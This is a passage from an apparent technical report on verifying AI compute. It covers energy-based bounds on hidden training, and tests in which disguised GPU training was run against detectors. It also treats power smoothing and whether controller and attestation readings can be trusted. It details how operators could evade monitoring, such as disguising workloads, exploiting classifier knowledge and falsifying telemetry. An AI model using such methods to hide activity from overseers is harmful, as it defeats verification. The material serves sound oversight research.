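β can exceed one without the GPU exceeding its limits because the unit is a full period of work in the declared format, fp16. Int8 operations run twice as fast as fp16 ones, so the GPU can do 1.16 units of hidden int8 work in 58% of the period. If the hidden work must also be fp16, γ falls to 1, the energy per hidden operation rises to 0.76 pJ, and β falls to 0.66.

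Kimpson and colleagues argue that hidden training of a frontier model would very likely use 16-bit numbers, because training in int8 would not produce a competitive model. That is reasonable for the A100, which has no 8-bit floating-point format, but less safe for newer chips. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training run on 6,144 GB200 GPUs that combined 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, and the GB200's 4-bit peak is four times its 16-bit peak. With γ = 4 and the A100's energy figures, the formula gives a β of about 1.6. Blackwell's figures are different, and nobody appears to have published the measurements needed to calculate its bound.

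### A test with matched energy

The 1.16 is an upper limit. It assumes that the declared work, idling and the hidden work all use their minimum energy in the same period, which may be physically impossible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested how much work they could actually hide.

A test on another A100 compared pairs of ten-second runs. The honest run did a fixed number of fp16 multiplications on data that took more energy to process, then stayed idle. The cheating run did the same number on data that took less energy and used the energy saved for hidden int8 work. In one set of eight repeats, the two runs averaged 1,291 and 1,279 joules, a difference of 0.9%. A cheating run passed if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average.

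| Declared work (h) | Hidden work that passed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.216 | 0.41 |

The worst case for this meter therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. In the 0.41 case, the repeat that used the most energy was only 0.86% below the alarm threshold, so little energy was left to use. When the declared work exceeded about h = 0.24, the cheating run took longer than ten seconds because real programs run below the published peak speeds.

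The 0.41 figure shows that the accounting problem is real, but it probably overstates how much training an operator could hide this way. The hidden operations used 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy used to multiply zeros, which produces nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues also ran int8 versions of a transformer block, the repeated unit of a language model, on real text and measured at least 2.53 pJ per operation. At 2.53 pJ, the same hidden energy would cover about 0.09 instead of 0.41.

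The operator would also need declared work whose data happens to take little energy to process, such as a model in which many of the weights are zero, and a verifier who doesn't know this. The operator cannot replace its model's real numbers with zeros without changing the results.

### Knowledge that lowers the bound

A verifier who knows more about the declared work, the hidden work or the idle GPU can narrow the ranges in the formula. Each row of the next table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column multiplies β by about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is what 10,000 A100s could do in 90 days at peak fp16 speed.

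| Added condition | Change in the formula | β | Hidden operations on 10,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in fp16 | Starting point | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| The verifier reruns the declared work at a known clock speed | Uncertainty about its cost falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the measured transformer blocks | Cost of a hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
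| The GPU always has a program and data loaded | Uncertainty about P₀ falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

The last column is only a rough guide to scale. Kimpson and colleagues do not give a bound for a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to divide the declared work among the GPUs. Still, it suggests that in the first row, the verifier could not rule out a hidden run well above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations on a cluster of this size. In the second row, the limit is just below that threshold.

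If the verifier reruns the declared program on the same data on its own GPUs and measures the energy, the operator can no longer gain an advantage by choosing data that takes less energy to process. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the two sets of GPUs. Measurements on three more A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, and Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 pJ. A gap of 0.2 pJ, which they use for hardware from different makers, would give a β of about 0.54. A verifier that cannot rerun the work might calculate its energy instead. An error of 4%, like that of Karfakis and colleagues' model, would give a β of about 0.4 at best.

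This step depends on knowing the clock speed. If the operator can run the declared work at a lower speed and voltage than the verifier does, the energy per operation may differ by a factor of 1.5, and β stays at about 1. Rerunning the work would then help the verifier almost not at all. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method available today can establish the clock speed when the operator is dishonest. The verifier would also need the operator's code, weights and input data, which companies may refuse to hand over.

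The largest proportional fall, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the operator's hidden work is useful, not from measuring the GPU under inspection. Kimpson and colleagues tested two versions of one transformer block from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, and do not claim that all useful work uses as much energy per operation. Their results suggest that some training would use less. Multiplying fp16 matrices of realistic numbers used at most 2.19 pJ per operation, including idle power, and most of the arithmetic in training consists of such multiplications. If hidden fp16 work uses 2.19 pJ per operation, the formula gives about 0.08, compared with 0.071 at 2.53 pJ. The difference is small, but it means that 2.53 pJ is not a safe minimum for training.

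**Ruling out a cold GPU.** The lowest idle reading, 62.9 watts, came from a GPU with no program loaded. A GPU that alternates between declared and hidden work always has a program and data in memory, and the lowest reading in that state was 73.4 watts. Using that reading instead narrows ΔP₀ to 31.3 watts and lowers β to 0.059. About 70% of what remains comes from the uncertainty about P₀. If a trusted sensor measured P₀ directly, only the meter's error of about 8.5 watts would be left, and β would fall to 0.030.

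These figures assume an otherwise perfect meter. A meter that read 5% too low on an A100 drawing its full 400 watts would miss 20 watts, enough to raise the 0.059 to about 0.08. A better meter would therefore help quite a lot at the bottom of the table, but little at the top, where uncertainty about the declared work dominates.

### What a management controller could contribute

A power meter outside the server cannot measure the clock speed, the voltage or how much memory is in use. A management controller may be able to report all three, so it could help with several of the conditions.

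| Condition | What a controller might report or do |
|---|---|
| Known clock speed and voltage | Read both, or set a clock limit |
| Known number format | Read counters of integer and floating-point activity |
| Known use of memory | Read memory traffic and the memory's own power |
| GPU not cold | Read memory in use, temperature and recent power |
| Known P₀ | Read power when the GPU is idle, but not P₀ separately while it works |
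| Cost of the declared work | Record the energy of an approved run |
| Minimum cost of hidden work | Nothing, since this is an assumption about the operator |

Clock speed and voltage matter most, because without them β stays at about 1 even if the verifier reruns the declared work. According to NVIDIA's manual, a GB200 system has energy, power, voltage and memory power readings for each GPU, though the available readings can change with the firmware. The manual lists clock speed for the CPUs but not for the GPUs. The voltage reading may be enough, because the energy per operation depends directly on voltage and depends on clock speed only through voltage. However, the manual does not specify where on the board the sensor measures voltage, and a reading from the supply side of the regulators would not help.

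A configuration file for GB200 GPUs in Google's published controller code lists more data for the controller to collect, including the GPU's finer activity counters, its memory traffic and the data rate of each link to other GPUs. The file also includes a control for the clock limit, and permissions for changes made from the host to the clock limit, power limits and power smoothing. A cloud company could perhaps use these permissions to fix the clock speed and stop a tenant from changing it. This would be simpler than recording every change in speed, and the company could then rerun the tenant's declared work at the same setting.

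The controller would be less useful for measuring P₀. It can record the power of an idle GPU between jobs, but during a job it reads only the sum of P₀ and the power used for computation. Leakage current also rises with chip temperature, so an idle reading from a cool GPU would be too low for a hot one. Kimpson and colleagues saw this kind of change after heavy work, when idle power fell from 96 to 77 watts over five successive measurements. A verifier could reduce the error by recording idle power at several temperatures and using the temperature reading to choose among them.

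If the verifier can trust all the readings, it can use the count of tensor-core activity instead and check the total against energy. A cloud company monitoring a tenant can do this if the controller on its servers publishes the activity counters. The energy limit matters more when the operator is the suspect, because an outside meter can measure energy without the operator's help.

An operator who can falsify the controller's reports removes most of the benefit. Suppose an independent meter measures the energy, and the operator reports a high clock speed and voltage while running the declared work at low ones. The verifier would then allow up to 1.5 times the energy the declared work used, and β would return to about 1. The false report would be worse than no report, because the verifier would believe β was 0.34.

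A false idle reading would do less harm. Overstating P₀ by 30 watts would add about 0.19 to β if each hidden operation uses 0.51 pJ, and about 0.04 if each uses 2.53 pJ. If the controller is also the only source of the energy figure, the operator can hide work without using data that takes little energy to process or reporting a false clock speed. Understating an A100's 400 watts by 10% would hide 40 watts, nearly as much as the whole uncertainty about idle power, and an operator free to choose the number could hide any amount of work. A verifier who does not trust the controller should therefore take energy readings from an independent meter and calculate β as if the clock speed were unknown.

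## Disguising training and what it costs

An operator or tenant who cannot falsify any readings can still disguise training by changing what the GPUs do. Most disguises slow the training down. Scher and Thiergart thought a state would tolerate a run that takes about 20% longer. If so, a verifier should worry most about disguises that lengthen a run by about 20% or less.

Three studies from 2026 tested disguises against the detectors described earlier. Rahman and Tajdari used their random forest, which reads nine GPU counters once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* used the probe on one GPU's power cable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* used the line tracker on the simulated power of a whole facility.

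### Five rounds against the random forest

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new ways to make training look like inference or non-AI work, measured how often the forest still flagged it, and then refitted the forest with the new recordings included. This produced 20 families of disguise. The table gives the share of disguised training that the forest flagged. For the last column, they fitted the forest on other disguises but not on the one being tested.

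| Round | Kind of disguise | Forest that had seen no disguises | Previous round's forest | Forest fitted on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the GPU is | 6–96% | – | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining earlier disguises | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
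| 4, several GPUs | Disguising a job that several GPUs share | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | – | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the forest had seen recordings of a disguise, it flagged that disguise every time. A verifier's problem is therefore the disguises it has not seen. On those, the forest's detection rate averaged 95.2% across 18 families, or 92.2% with the two families from round five included. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote the average as 98.2%, which is actually the forest's accuracy on the whole collection.)

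These averages weight every family equally, but an operator would choose the one that best evades detection. Five of the 20 families had detection rates below 90%. The lowest rate was 43%, when an attacker who knew the classifier mixed LoRA fine-tuning with inference. Outside round five, the lowest was 59%, for training that kept the GPU lightly used.

The test in the last column is also easier than detecting a truly new disguise, because the fitting data included other disguises from the same round, some of them very similar. The previous round's forest better shows how well a classifier handles disguises it hasn't seen. It missed about half of the training in round three, up to 29% of the multi-GPU training in round four and up to 94% in round five.

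A regulator should expect developers who want to disguise training to know roughly how its classifier works. Rahman and Tajdari have released their own classifier, and their whole experiment took about 117 GPU-hours, so a developer could build a similar one with little compute and test disguises on it in private. This makes round five more likely than Rahman and Tajdari suggest when they call it a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier.

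If the misses are random, a 43% detection rate would almost certainly let the three-of-five rule catch the run within an hour. But the 43% is an average over three variants of the disguise, and the forest may have missed some variants nearly all the time.

Rahman and Tajdari do not report how often the refitted forests wrongly flagged permitted work in these tests. The rate probably rises as a forest learns more disguises, because disguised training is designed to resemble permitted work. That would also explain why the forest made errors only on the collection that included disguises.

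Some disguises raised power use outside the GPU. On the desktop computer with the smart plug, everything except the GPU used 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts under four families of disguise that kept the CPU busy. The nine GPU counters could not show this increase. A management controller can often read CPU and whole-server power as well, so its readings might reveal disguises that GPU counters miss. Nobody has tested this on an eight-GPU server, where the increase would be a much smaller share of total power.

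### The price in training speed

Gargiulo and Kulp disguised the training of their 17 models in four ways and recorded 680 traces. They measured how often the probe detected the disguised training and how the disguises affected training speed. The detection figures below are 95% intervals, and the speed figures come from four of the models.

| Disguise | Detected by a forest that had seen no disguises | Detected by a forest fitted on the other three | Training speed lost |
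|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the weight update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Mixing LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

A run that loses 28% of its speed takes 1.4 times as long, and one that loses 69% takes 3.3 times as long. A 90-day run would last between 125 and 293 days. An operator could add GPUs instead of waiting, but then the verifier would have more GPUs to detect.

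LoRA was the hardest case in both studies. It changes so few weights that the update takes up about 1% of a disguised recording. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the short dip in current during the update, which raised the detection rate to at least 98%. But they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the 98% doesn't measure how well it would work against a new one. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they hadn't used to set its threshold.

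The rule may not work for frontier training. It averages the current over 20 milliseconds, but the update would last only about 0.2 milliseconds in the earlier example with 16,000 H100s. However, standard LoRA only adjusts an existing model, while a developer who trains a large model from scratch has to change all the weights. The low detection rates for LoRA are therefore a bigger problem for rules on fine-tuning than for rules on training from scratch.

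### Hiding the rhythm of a large run

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight kinds of disguise at 46 different settings. In 43 of the settings, the line tracker detected at least 95% of the five-minute traces. Five kinds, including filling in the low-power phases and mixing the run with other jobs, hid no traces. Irregular pauses between steps hid up to 24% of traces, but at that setting the run took 2.6 times as long.

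Varying the amount of work from step to step was the exception. One form of it hid 55% of the traces and another hid 73%, with no loss of speed. The cost is that the model learns less from the same amount of text. Kimpson and colleagues explain this with a standard approximation for the progress made in one training step:

progress = B / (B + B_noise)

B is the amount of text in the step's batch, and B_noise is the batch size at which a step makes half the maximum possible progress. In the experiment, a normal batch was 8 units of text and B_noise was about 14. A batch four times as large would give only 1.9 times the progress, so the largest steps waste much of their text.

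In a test that trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens, the form of disguise that hid 55% of traces needed 267% more compute to reach the same loss (prediction error). The form that hid 73% needed less extra compute, at 93%, or 81% after the training settings were retuned. The formula had predicted 163% for the first form, so it is only a rough guide. It also predicts less extra compute when B_noise is much larger than the batch, and the figure for a frontier model could be quite different.

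The extra compute would also raise the energy readings. A training run that used 49 gigawatt-hours undisguised would need about 95 with the disguise that adds less compute, before any retuning. Pauses would lengthen the run without adding arithmetic.

A verifier can also watch for longer than five minutes. Kimpson and colleagues compared each trace's score with those of 5,000 traces without a dominant training run. If p is the share of those scores that are at least as high, the trace contributes a factor of

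1 / (2√p)

The verifier multiplies the factors together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A trace with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five such traces in a row would trigger an alarm. A trace with p above 0.25 reduces it.

In simulations of 200 day-long runs with each form of the disguise, the test caught every run with the 55% form within six hours. With the 73% form, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% after a day, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. For 25 of the runs it missed, the product did not tend to grow, so longer monitoring would not catch them. A more elaborate version of the tracker raised the share of five-minute traces detected only from 28% to 36%.

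All these results assume 20 readings a second, far more than most management controllers provide.

### The backward pass and energy per token

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics limits every disguise. Training takes three times as many operations per token as inference because of the backward pass. They conclude that training also uses three times as much energy per token, and that an evader can only shift this energy around or do less training.

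Training takes about three times as many operations per token as processing prompts, but a power sensor does not measure tokens. Suppose two H100s both work at 40% of their peak speed on a model with 8 billion weights. One trains on about 8,200 tokens per second, and the other processes prompts at about 24,700 tokens per second. They do the same number of operations per second and could draw the same power.

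Training does not always use more energy per token than inference. An H100 generating text for a single user draws around 300 watts and produces at most about 210 tokens per second with a model of this size, so it uses at least 1.4 joules per token. An H100 that is training uses about 0.085 joules per token, even at 700 watts. Batching reduces the energy that decode uses per token. A verifier who knew the number of tokens would therefore also need to know how many the model had read, how many it had generated and how large the batches were.

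The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari propose for practical use depends little on this argument. Its second forest ignores the power level, so an operator gains nothing by matching the power level of an inference service.

The argument is stronger if the verifier has a reliable record of how much inference customers received. The operator would then have to explain any energy use beyond what that inference needed. The hidden-compute bound relies on the same accounting and has the same uncertainty about how much energy the declared work should have used. This accounting works best for GPUs that the operator declares idle or lightly used.

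### Power smoothing to protect the grid

Operators also flatten their power use for reasons unrelated to verification. Utilities may limit how fast a large customer's load can change and how much it can swing at certain frequencies. Choukse and colleagues, at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, warn that a load swinging at the natural frequency of a transmission line or a turbine shaft can cause damaging oscillations. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida, whose output was swinging by about 200 megawatts, set off a grid oscillation that ended only when the unit went offline. The power draw of a very large training run could swing by more than that.

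*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta smooths its load by running extra arithmetic on waiting GPUs in a 150-megawatt data center with 83,000 GB200s. Meta's software can make an otherwise idle GPU draw nearly 800 watts. The paper reports that the software completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power draw and slowed the training by less than 3%.

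NVIDIA also builds smoothing into its hardware. On the GB200, an operator can set a power floor of up to 90% of the GPU's limit and control how fast power rises and falls. A cloud company can change these settings out-of-band, without the tenant's involvement. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes similar controls in the newer GB300, along with capacitors in the rack's power supplies that charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when they draw a lot.

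| Method | Effect on the GPU's own readings | Effect on a meter outside the rack | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra arithmetic on the GPU | Flattens them | Flattens them | Less than 3% of speed at Meta, less than 5% at Microsoft, plus energy |
| Power floor in the GPU | Removes dips below the floor | Removes the same dips | 10.5% more energy, in a simulation with a 90% floor |
| Capacitors in the power supplies | None | Flattens short swings | Half the volume of each power supply |
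| Larger storage in the rack | None | Flattens longer swings | $3,500 in parts for a 10-kilowatt prototype |

Storage hides the pattern only from meters on the grid side. When NVIDIA trained a language model on a rack with the new power supplies, the peak power drawn from the grid fell by 30%, but the supplies' output to the servers had the same spikes as before. A verifier with its own meter could place it between the storage and the GPUs or, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest, on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps.

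The GB300's capacitors store only 65 joules per GPU. In the ten-minute example, the training GPU's power falls 275 watts below its average for 0.2 seconds in each step, so storage would need to absorb 55 joules, which is just within the capacitors' capacity. A step five times as long would require 275 joules, and the 30-second checkpoint would require about 15,000.

Larger energy storage is not very expensive. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a $3,500 prototype that works with any training software. At the same price per watt, the parts for a 100-megawatt site would cost about $35 million, which is small compared with the cost of the GPUs.

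Smoothing inside the GPU is a bigger problem for a management controller, because it can also hide checkpoint pauses that even slow readings would otherwise show. With a 90% floor, a GPU with a 1,200-watt limit would draw at least 1,080 watts throughout a pause, unless the pause lasted longer than the delay the operator had set.

Hardware power-smoothing settings are also evidence of training. An inference service has little reason to spend energy on a high power floor, because its GPUs do not all pause together. If a controller found a 90% floor on GPUs declared as chatbot servers, the verifier would have grounds to ask why, though the operator might use the same settings everywhere. Smoothing done in software may leave no such setting for the controller to read.

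Wear may limit how long operators use the built-in feature. Choukse and colleagues expect it to last a reasonable time compared with a GPU's typical five years, but Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts the feature's service life at one to two years, depending on use.

It is unclear how well the line tracker would work against smoothing on the GPUs, because nobody appears to have tested it on a smoothed cluster. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, filling in the low-power phases never hid a run, but Ardestani and colleagues saw the pulses disappear completely. Both results could be true, since the tracker can find a rhythm too weak to see in a graph.

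### Splitting a run across providers

A developer can also try to stay below a reporting threshold by dividing a training run among several cloud companies. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist call splitting or modifying work to avoid regulation "compute structuring". They conclude that it is probably detectable under realistic assumptions about what cloud companies can do.

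The parts of a split run are still large. If a developer divided 10²⁶ operations equally among ten cloud companies, each part would be 10²⁵ operations and need about 3,800 H100s for 90 days. Any cloud company would notice a customer of that size. Adding up the parts is harder because the companies would have to share records and know which accounts belong to the same developer. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests a government program for sharing this information, and notes that cloud companies already collect data on their customers' utilization and network traffic.

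Rahman and Tajdari point out that this defense works only if each company can recognize training on its own machines. If the developer also disguises the work and the companies recognize only 43% of it, they would count 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. It would be safer to first add up each customer's billing records across companies, then look more closely only at customers who could have passed the threshold.

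A developer might instead spread a training run over many small sites of its own. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that recent training algorithms could make this possible at frontier scale. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* agrees that such methods could make training harder to detect, but argues that export controls would still work. Transformer considers the risk small for now, because few companies could afford to build so many sites and governments could track their chip purchases.

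Distributed training would weaken the evidence in power readings if GPUs at different sites exchanged results less often and so paused together less often. Developers could also cause this without meaning to hide anything. Choukse and colleagues ask developers to explore less synchronized training methods because these would strain the power grid less, but note that they can make the trained model less accurate.

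### Whether defenders have the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored", especially when training uses several GPUs. The overheads measured so far support this conclusion. Every disguise that hid a substantial share of training had an overhead well above the 20% that Scher and Thiergart thought tolerable. Mixing LoRA with inference reduced training speed by at least a third, and varying the work per step required at least 81% more compute.

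None of the experiments used more than eight real GPUs at once, and Kimpson and colleagues used a tiny model to measure how much disguise impaired learning. Rahman and Tajdari say disguises would be uneconomical at frontier scale, but they did not measure the cost of any of their own.

Their explanation for the multi-GPU result is also doubtful. They attribute it partly to distinctive NVLink traffic, but none of their nine counters measures that traffic. The forest must have picked up indirect effects, such as changes in power or utilization. A run on thousands of GPUs would probably produce more of these effects, because more GPUs have to wait for each other, but no test has shown that they remain detectable when a run of that size is disguised.

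In each of the three studies, the same researchers designed both the disguises and the detectors. Rahman and Tajdari changed only training code written in PyTorch, a standard software library, and did not rewrite the low-level programs that run on the GPU. A frontier developer has engineers who write such programs and could spend months on a disguise, which might then add much less overhead than the disguises measured so far.

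Power smoothing already has a much lower overhead. Meta's version slows training by less than 3%, and operators have a legitimate reason to use it. It would not hide training from every detector, since memory use and other counters may still reveal the job, but none of the three studies tested GPUs with production smoothing turned on.

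## Whether the readings can be trusted

A developer can disguise training by changing what the GPUs do, but the readings remain accurate. Anyone who can falsify the readings can hide training without changing the workload or slowing it down.

### Tenants and operators

Tenants cannot normally reach the management controller, and cloud companies already rely on this. NICo, an NVIDIA program for running rented servers, treats the rented machine as untrustworthy, and its design rules require all monitoring of it to be out-of-band.

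A cloud company can therefore use the controller's power readings today to check on a tenant, for example one that says its 4,000 rented GPUs only serve a chatbot. But it has to limit what the tenant can change from the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of NVIDIA's H100, assumes that an attacker who controls the host may install different firmware on the GPU. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the main firmware images before running them, so a tenant probably could not install its own version. An older, flawed version with a valid signature might still work, so the company should check firmware versions between tenants.

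A data center's operator administers the controller and can open the server, so a developer that runs its own data center can decide what readings a regulator receives. The same problem arises when a cloud company reports on a tenant in which it has invested. Agreements between states and checks on frontier developers' own sites therefore need guarantees that today's equipment does not provide. Kimpson and colleagues write that there is not yet a tamper-resistant way to read GPU counters, or monitoring firmware that can prove its own identity.

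### From the sensor to the verifier

A false reading can enter at any point between the sensor and the verifier. The remedy depends on where it enters.

| Link | How a reading can go wrong | What would protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | An altered circuit or calibration value makes it read low | Seals that show tampering, and comparison with another meter |
| GPU firmware | Changed firmware returns a false number | Proof that the GPU runs known firmware |
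| Bus | Another device changes or replaces the message | A digital signature made inside the GPU |
| Controller firmware | The controller publishes a different number, or an old one | The GPU's signature, which the controller cannot produce |
| Transmission | Someone on the network alters, repeats, delays or drops readings | The GPU's signature, a fresh challenge and a deadline |

If the GPU signed its own readings, the verifier would no longer have to trust the bus, the controller or the network to leave them unchanged. The sensor and the GPU's firmware would still need protection, because a signature proves where a reading came from and not that it is correct. If someone altered the sensor to read 10% low, the GPU would still sign the incorrect reading.

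*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who would spend heavily to defeat a mechanism but want to avoid discovery from those who do not mind being discovered. Seals that reveal tampering may be enough against a developer who wants to appear compliant, if inspectors check them often enough. Seals would not stop a state that is ready to break an agreement openly, though the verifier would at least learn of the breach.

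Signing the readings does not stop them from going missing. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's security features do not protect availability, so whoever controls the host can switch things off. The verifier therefore needs a rule for gaps, such as counting every missing hour as an hour at full power. If a GPU sent nothing for two days in a 90-day period, about 2% of its capacity for that period would count as possible hidden work. The verifier could tolerate that from a few broken machines, but not from a whole data center.

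### Flaws in controller firmware

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes a firmware package common in data center servers. Working without the source code, the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. The firmware lacked several protections against memory errors that modern systems usually have, and one flaw let an attacker take over the controller without logging in. The researchers also used the controller to get into the host's operating system. They warn that such a compromise can be difficult or impossible to detect.

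The firmware's maker, AMI, received the details so that it could fix the flaws. The 18 vulnerabilities were all in one company's package, so they do not show how secure other controllers are. But the package is widely used outside NVIDIA's own systems, and the missing protections suggest that its designers did not expect determined attackers.

These findings matter most when the party being monitored is a tenant rather than the operator. A tenant that can reach a vulnerable controller over the network may gain the operator's power to falsify readings, which is why NVIDIA advises keeping controllers on isolated networks and patching them quickly. An operator already has the administrator's password, so it could change the settings even if the firmware were perfectly secure.

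### What attestation proves

Attestation is a way to find out which firmware a device is running without trusting its owner. It builds on measured boot, in which each piece of firmware calculates a hash of the next piece before running it as the device starts. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the firmware. The device stores the hashes where later firmware cannot overwrite them.

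The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard set of messages for asking a device about these hashes. The exchange has four steps:

- The verifier asks for the device's certificates, which link its key to the manufacturer.
- The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce.
- The device signs the nonce together with its hashes, using a private key that should never leave the chip.
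- The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the manufacturer's published values.

The nonce prevents replay, because an earlier answer would contain a different nonce. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's signing key derives from a unique identity that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture.

Current GPUs can prove what firmware they run, but they do not appear to sign their telemetry. In attestation, a "measurement" is a hash of firmware or settings, not a sensor reading. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes NVIDIA's GPUs as signing measurements of firmware and configuration, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes attestation as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch. Neither paper describes a signed figure for power or utilization. Monfared and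 colleagues write that the H100 has no built-in sealed log of its use, and that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

Management controllers can have attestation too. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* covers BlueField, a network card with its own processor and controller. A separate security chip holds measurements of the controller's firmware, and NVIDIA makes them available through Redfish. If server makers did the same for the server's main controller, a verifier could confirm that it runs an approved version. Inspectors would also have to review that version's code to establish that it gives the operator no way to edit readings.

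Attestation is also vulnerable to physical attack, which matters more for verification than for ordinary cloud security because an operator under inspection has the machine in its own building for years. Attestation's designers mostly wanted to protect a customer's data from a curious or hacked cloud company, and NVIDIA does not promise to resist advanced physical attacks. Monfared and colleagues cite work that broke such protections at low cost. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers NVIDIA's system on the H100 the most relevant one available, but rates attestation of AI workloads as still needing research and development before regulators could depend on it.

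### Signed readings and meters that only count up

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their classifier works against an operator only if the counters are genuine. They set three conditions:

- **A protected read path.** The monitoring program must get the counters from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as a protected part of the GPU's firmware.
- **An authenticated channel.** The GPU must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware and include a nonce, so that nobody can substitute readings from permitted work or replay old ones.
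- **Secure boot of the monitor.** The verifier must be able to confirm that the program and its classifier are the approved ones, and not a version that labels everything as inference.

A signed power reading could take the form

signature = Sign(key; GPU identity, nonce, sequence number, start time, end time, energy total)

The nonce shows that the GPU signed the message after the verifier sent the challenge, but the readings inside could be an hour old. The start and end times show what period the readings cover, and a gap in the sequence numbers reveals a missing message.

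The extra data from signing would be manageable. With a signature of about 100 bytes, the whole message might be 200 bytes and take about 20 milliseconds on a 100-kilohertz SMBus. If eight GPUs each signed a reading every second, the messages would fill about 16% of the bus. If each GPU instead signed a hash of its last 60 readings once a minute, the signatures would take up about 0.3% of the bus.

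The energy total also needs protection from resets. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, the total that its host software collects resets whenever someone reloads the GPU's driver. O'Gara and colleagues propose counters that can only increase and keep their value without power. Saving the value constantly would wear out the chip's permanent memory, so one option is to save it every hour or so and round it up at each restart. For a 700-watt GPU that saves hourly, adding 0.7 kilowatt-hours per restart would ensure the total is never too low.

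They would prefer secure meters that directly count arithmetic operations or tensor-core use, because ordinary performance counters are designed for programmers and users can reset them. A signed count of operations would avoid most of the uncertainty about energy per operation. But new circuits could take several years to reach production, and GPUs sold in the meantime would lack them.

Signed power readings might be available sooner. GPUs that support attestation already have an identity key and a power sensor, so NVIDIA could perhaps release a firmware update that makes them sign their power readings. The change would not be trivial, because Gu and colleagues' evidence suggests that only one security processor inside the H100 can use the identity key, and the readings would have to reach that processor by a protected route.

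A foreign government would also have to trust NVIDIA, which writes the firmware and controls the keys. Gu and colleagues found the system proprietary and hard to inspect. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to such a mechanism unless several countries had approved it. This would help address concerns about later changes, but not doubts about the original design.

### Comparing power figures

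Until GPUs sign their readings, a verifier can compare them with power measured elsewhere. The operator's controller can collect readings from both the GPUs and the power supplies, so at least one meter should belong to the verifier. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* expects that such meters will usually be at the rack or the building's supply, where a technician can clamp one around an input cable and seal it.

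Suppose an eight-H100 server draws 7,900 watts at the verifier's meter. In NVIDIA's example server, the other components can draw at most 4,600 watts, so the GPUs must be drawing at least 3,300 watts, or about 410 each. Using this calculation, the verifier could reject a report of 300 watts per GPU, but could not detect a false report of 450 watts if the true figure were 700.

Tests on a similar server could narrow this range. If they showed that the other components draw 2,300 ± 300 watts under this load, the GPUs' total would be 5,600 ± 300 watts, and the operator could understate it by about 5% without creating a contradiction. Across 1,000 servers over 90 days, that 5% is about 650 megawatt-hours, enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations at 1.8 picojoules each, which is far below the legal thresholds. So the comparison is a good defense against large false reports, as long as the meter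 is sound and the tests match the real servers.

Agreement between the figures shows only that the total is about right. An operator could swap the readings of a busy GPU and an idle one without changing the sum. If the verifier's meter covers a whole rack, the operator could also swap readings between servers. Inspectors might catch swaps between servers by moving a portable meter among randomly chosen ones. If 5% of the servers sent false readings, a check of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. But inspectors would have to install the meter without warning, or the operator could correct the readings first.

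No external meter measures utilization, memory use or clock speed. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine counters, of which a verifier could check power directly and temperature roughly. The verifier could check the other seven only by looking for unlikely combinations, such as a GPU that reports 5% utilization while drawing 650 watts.

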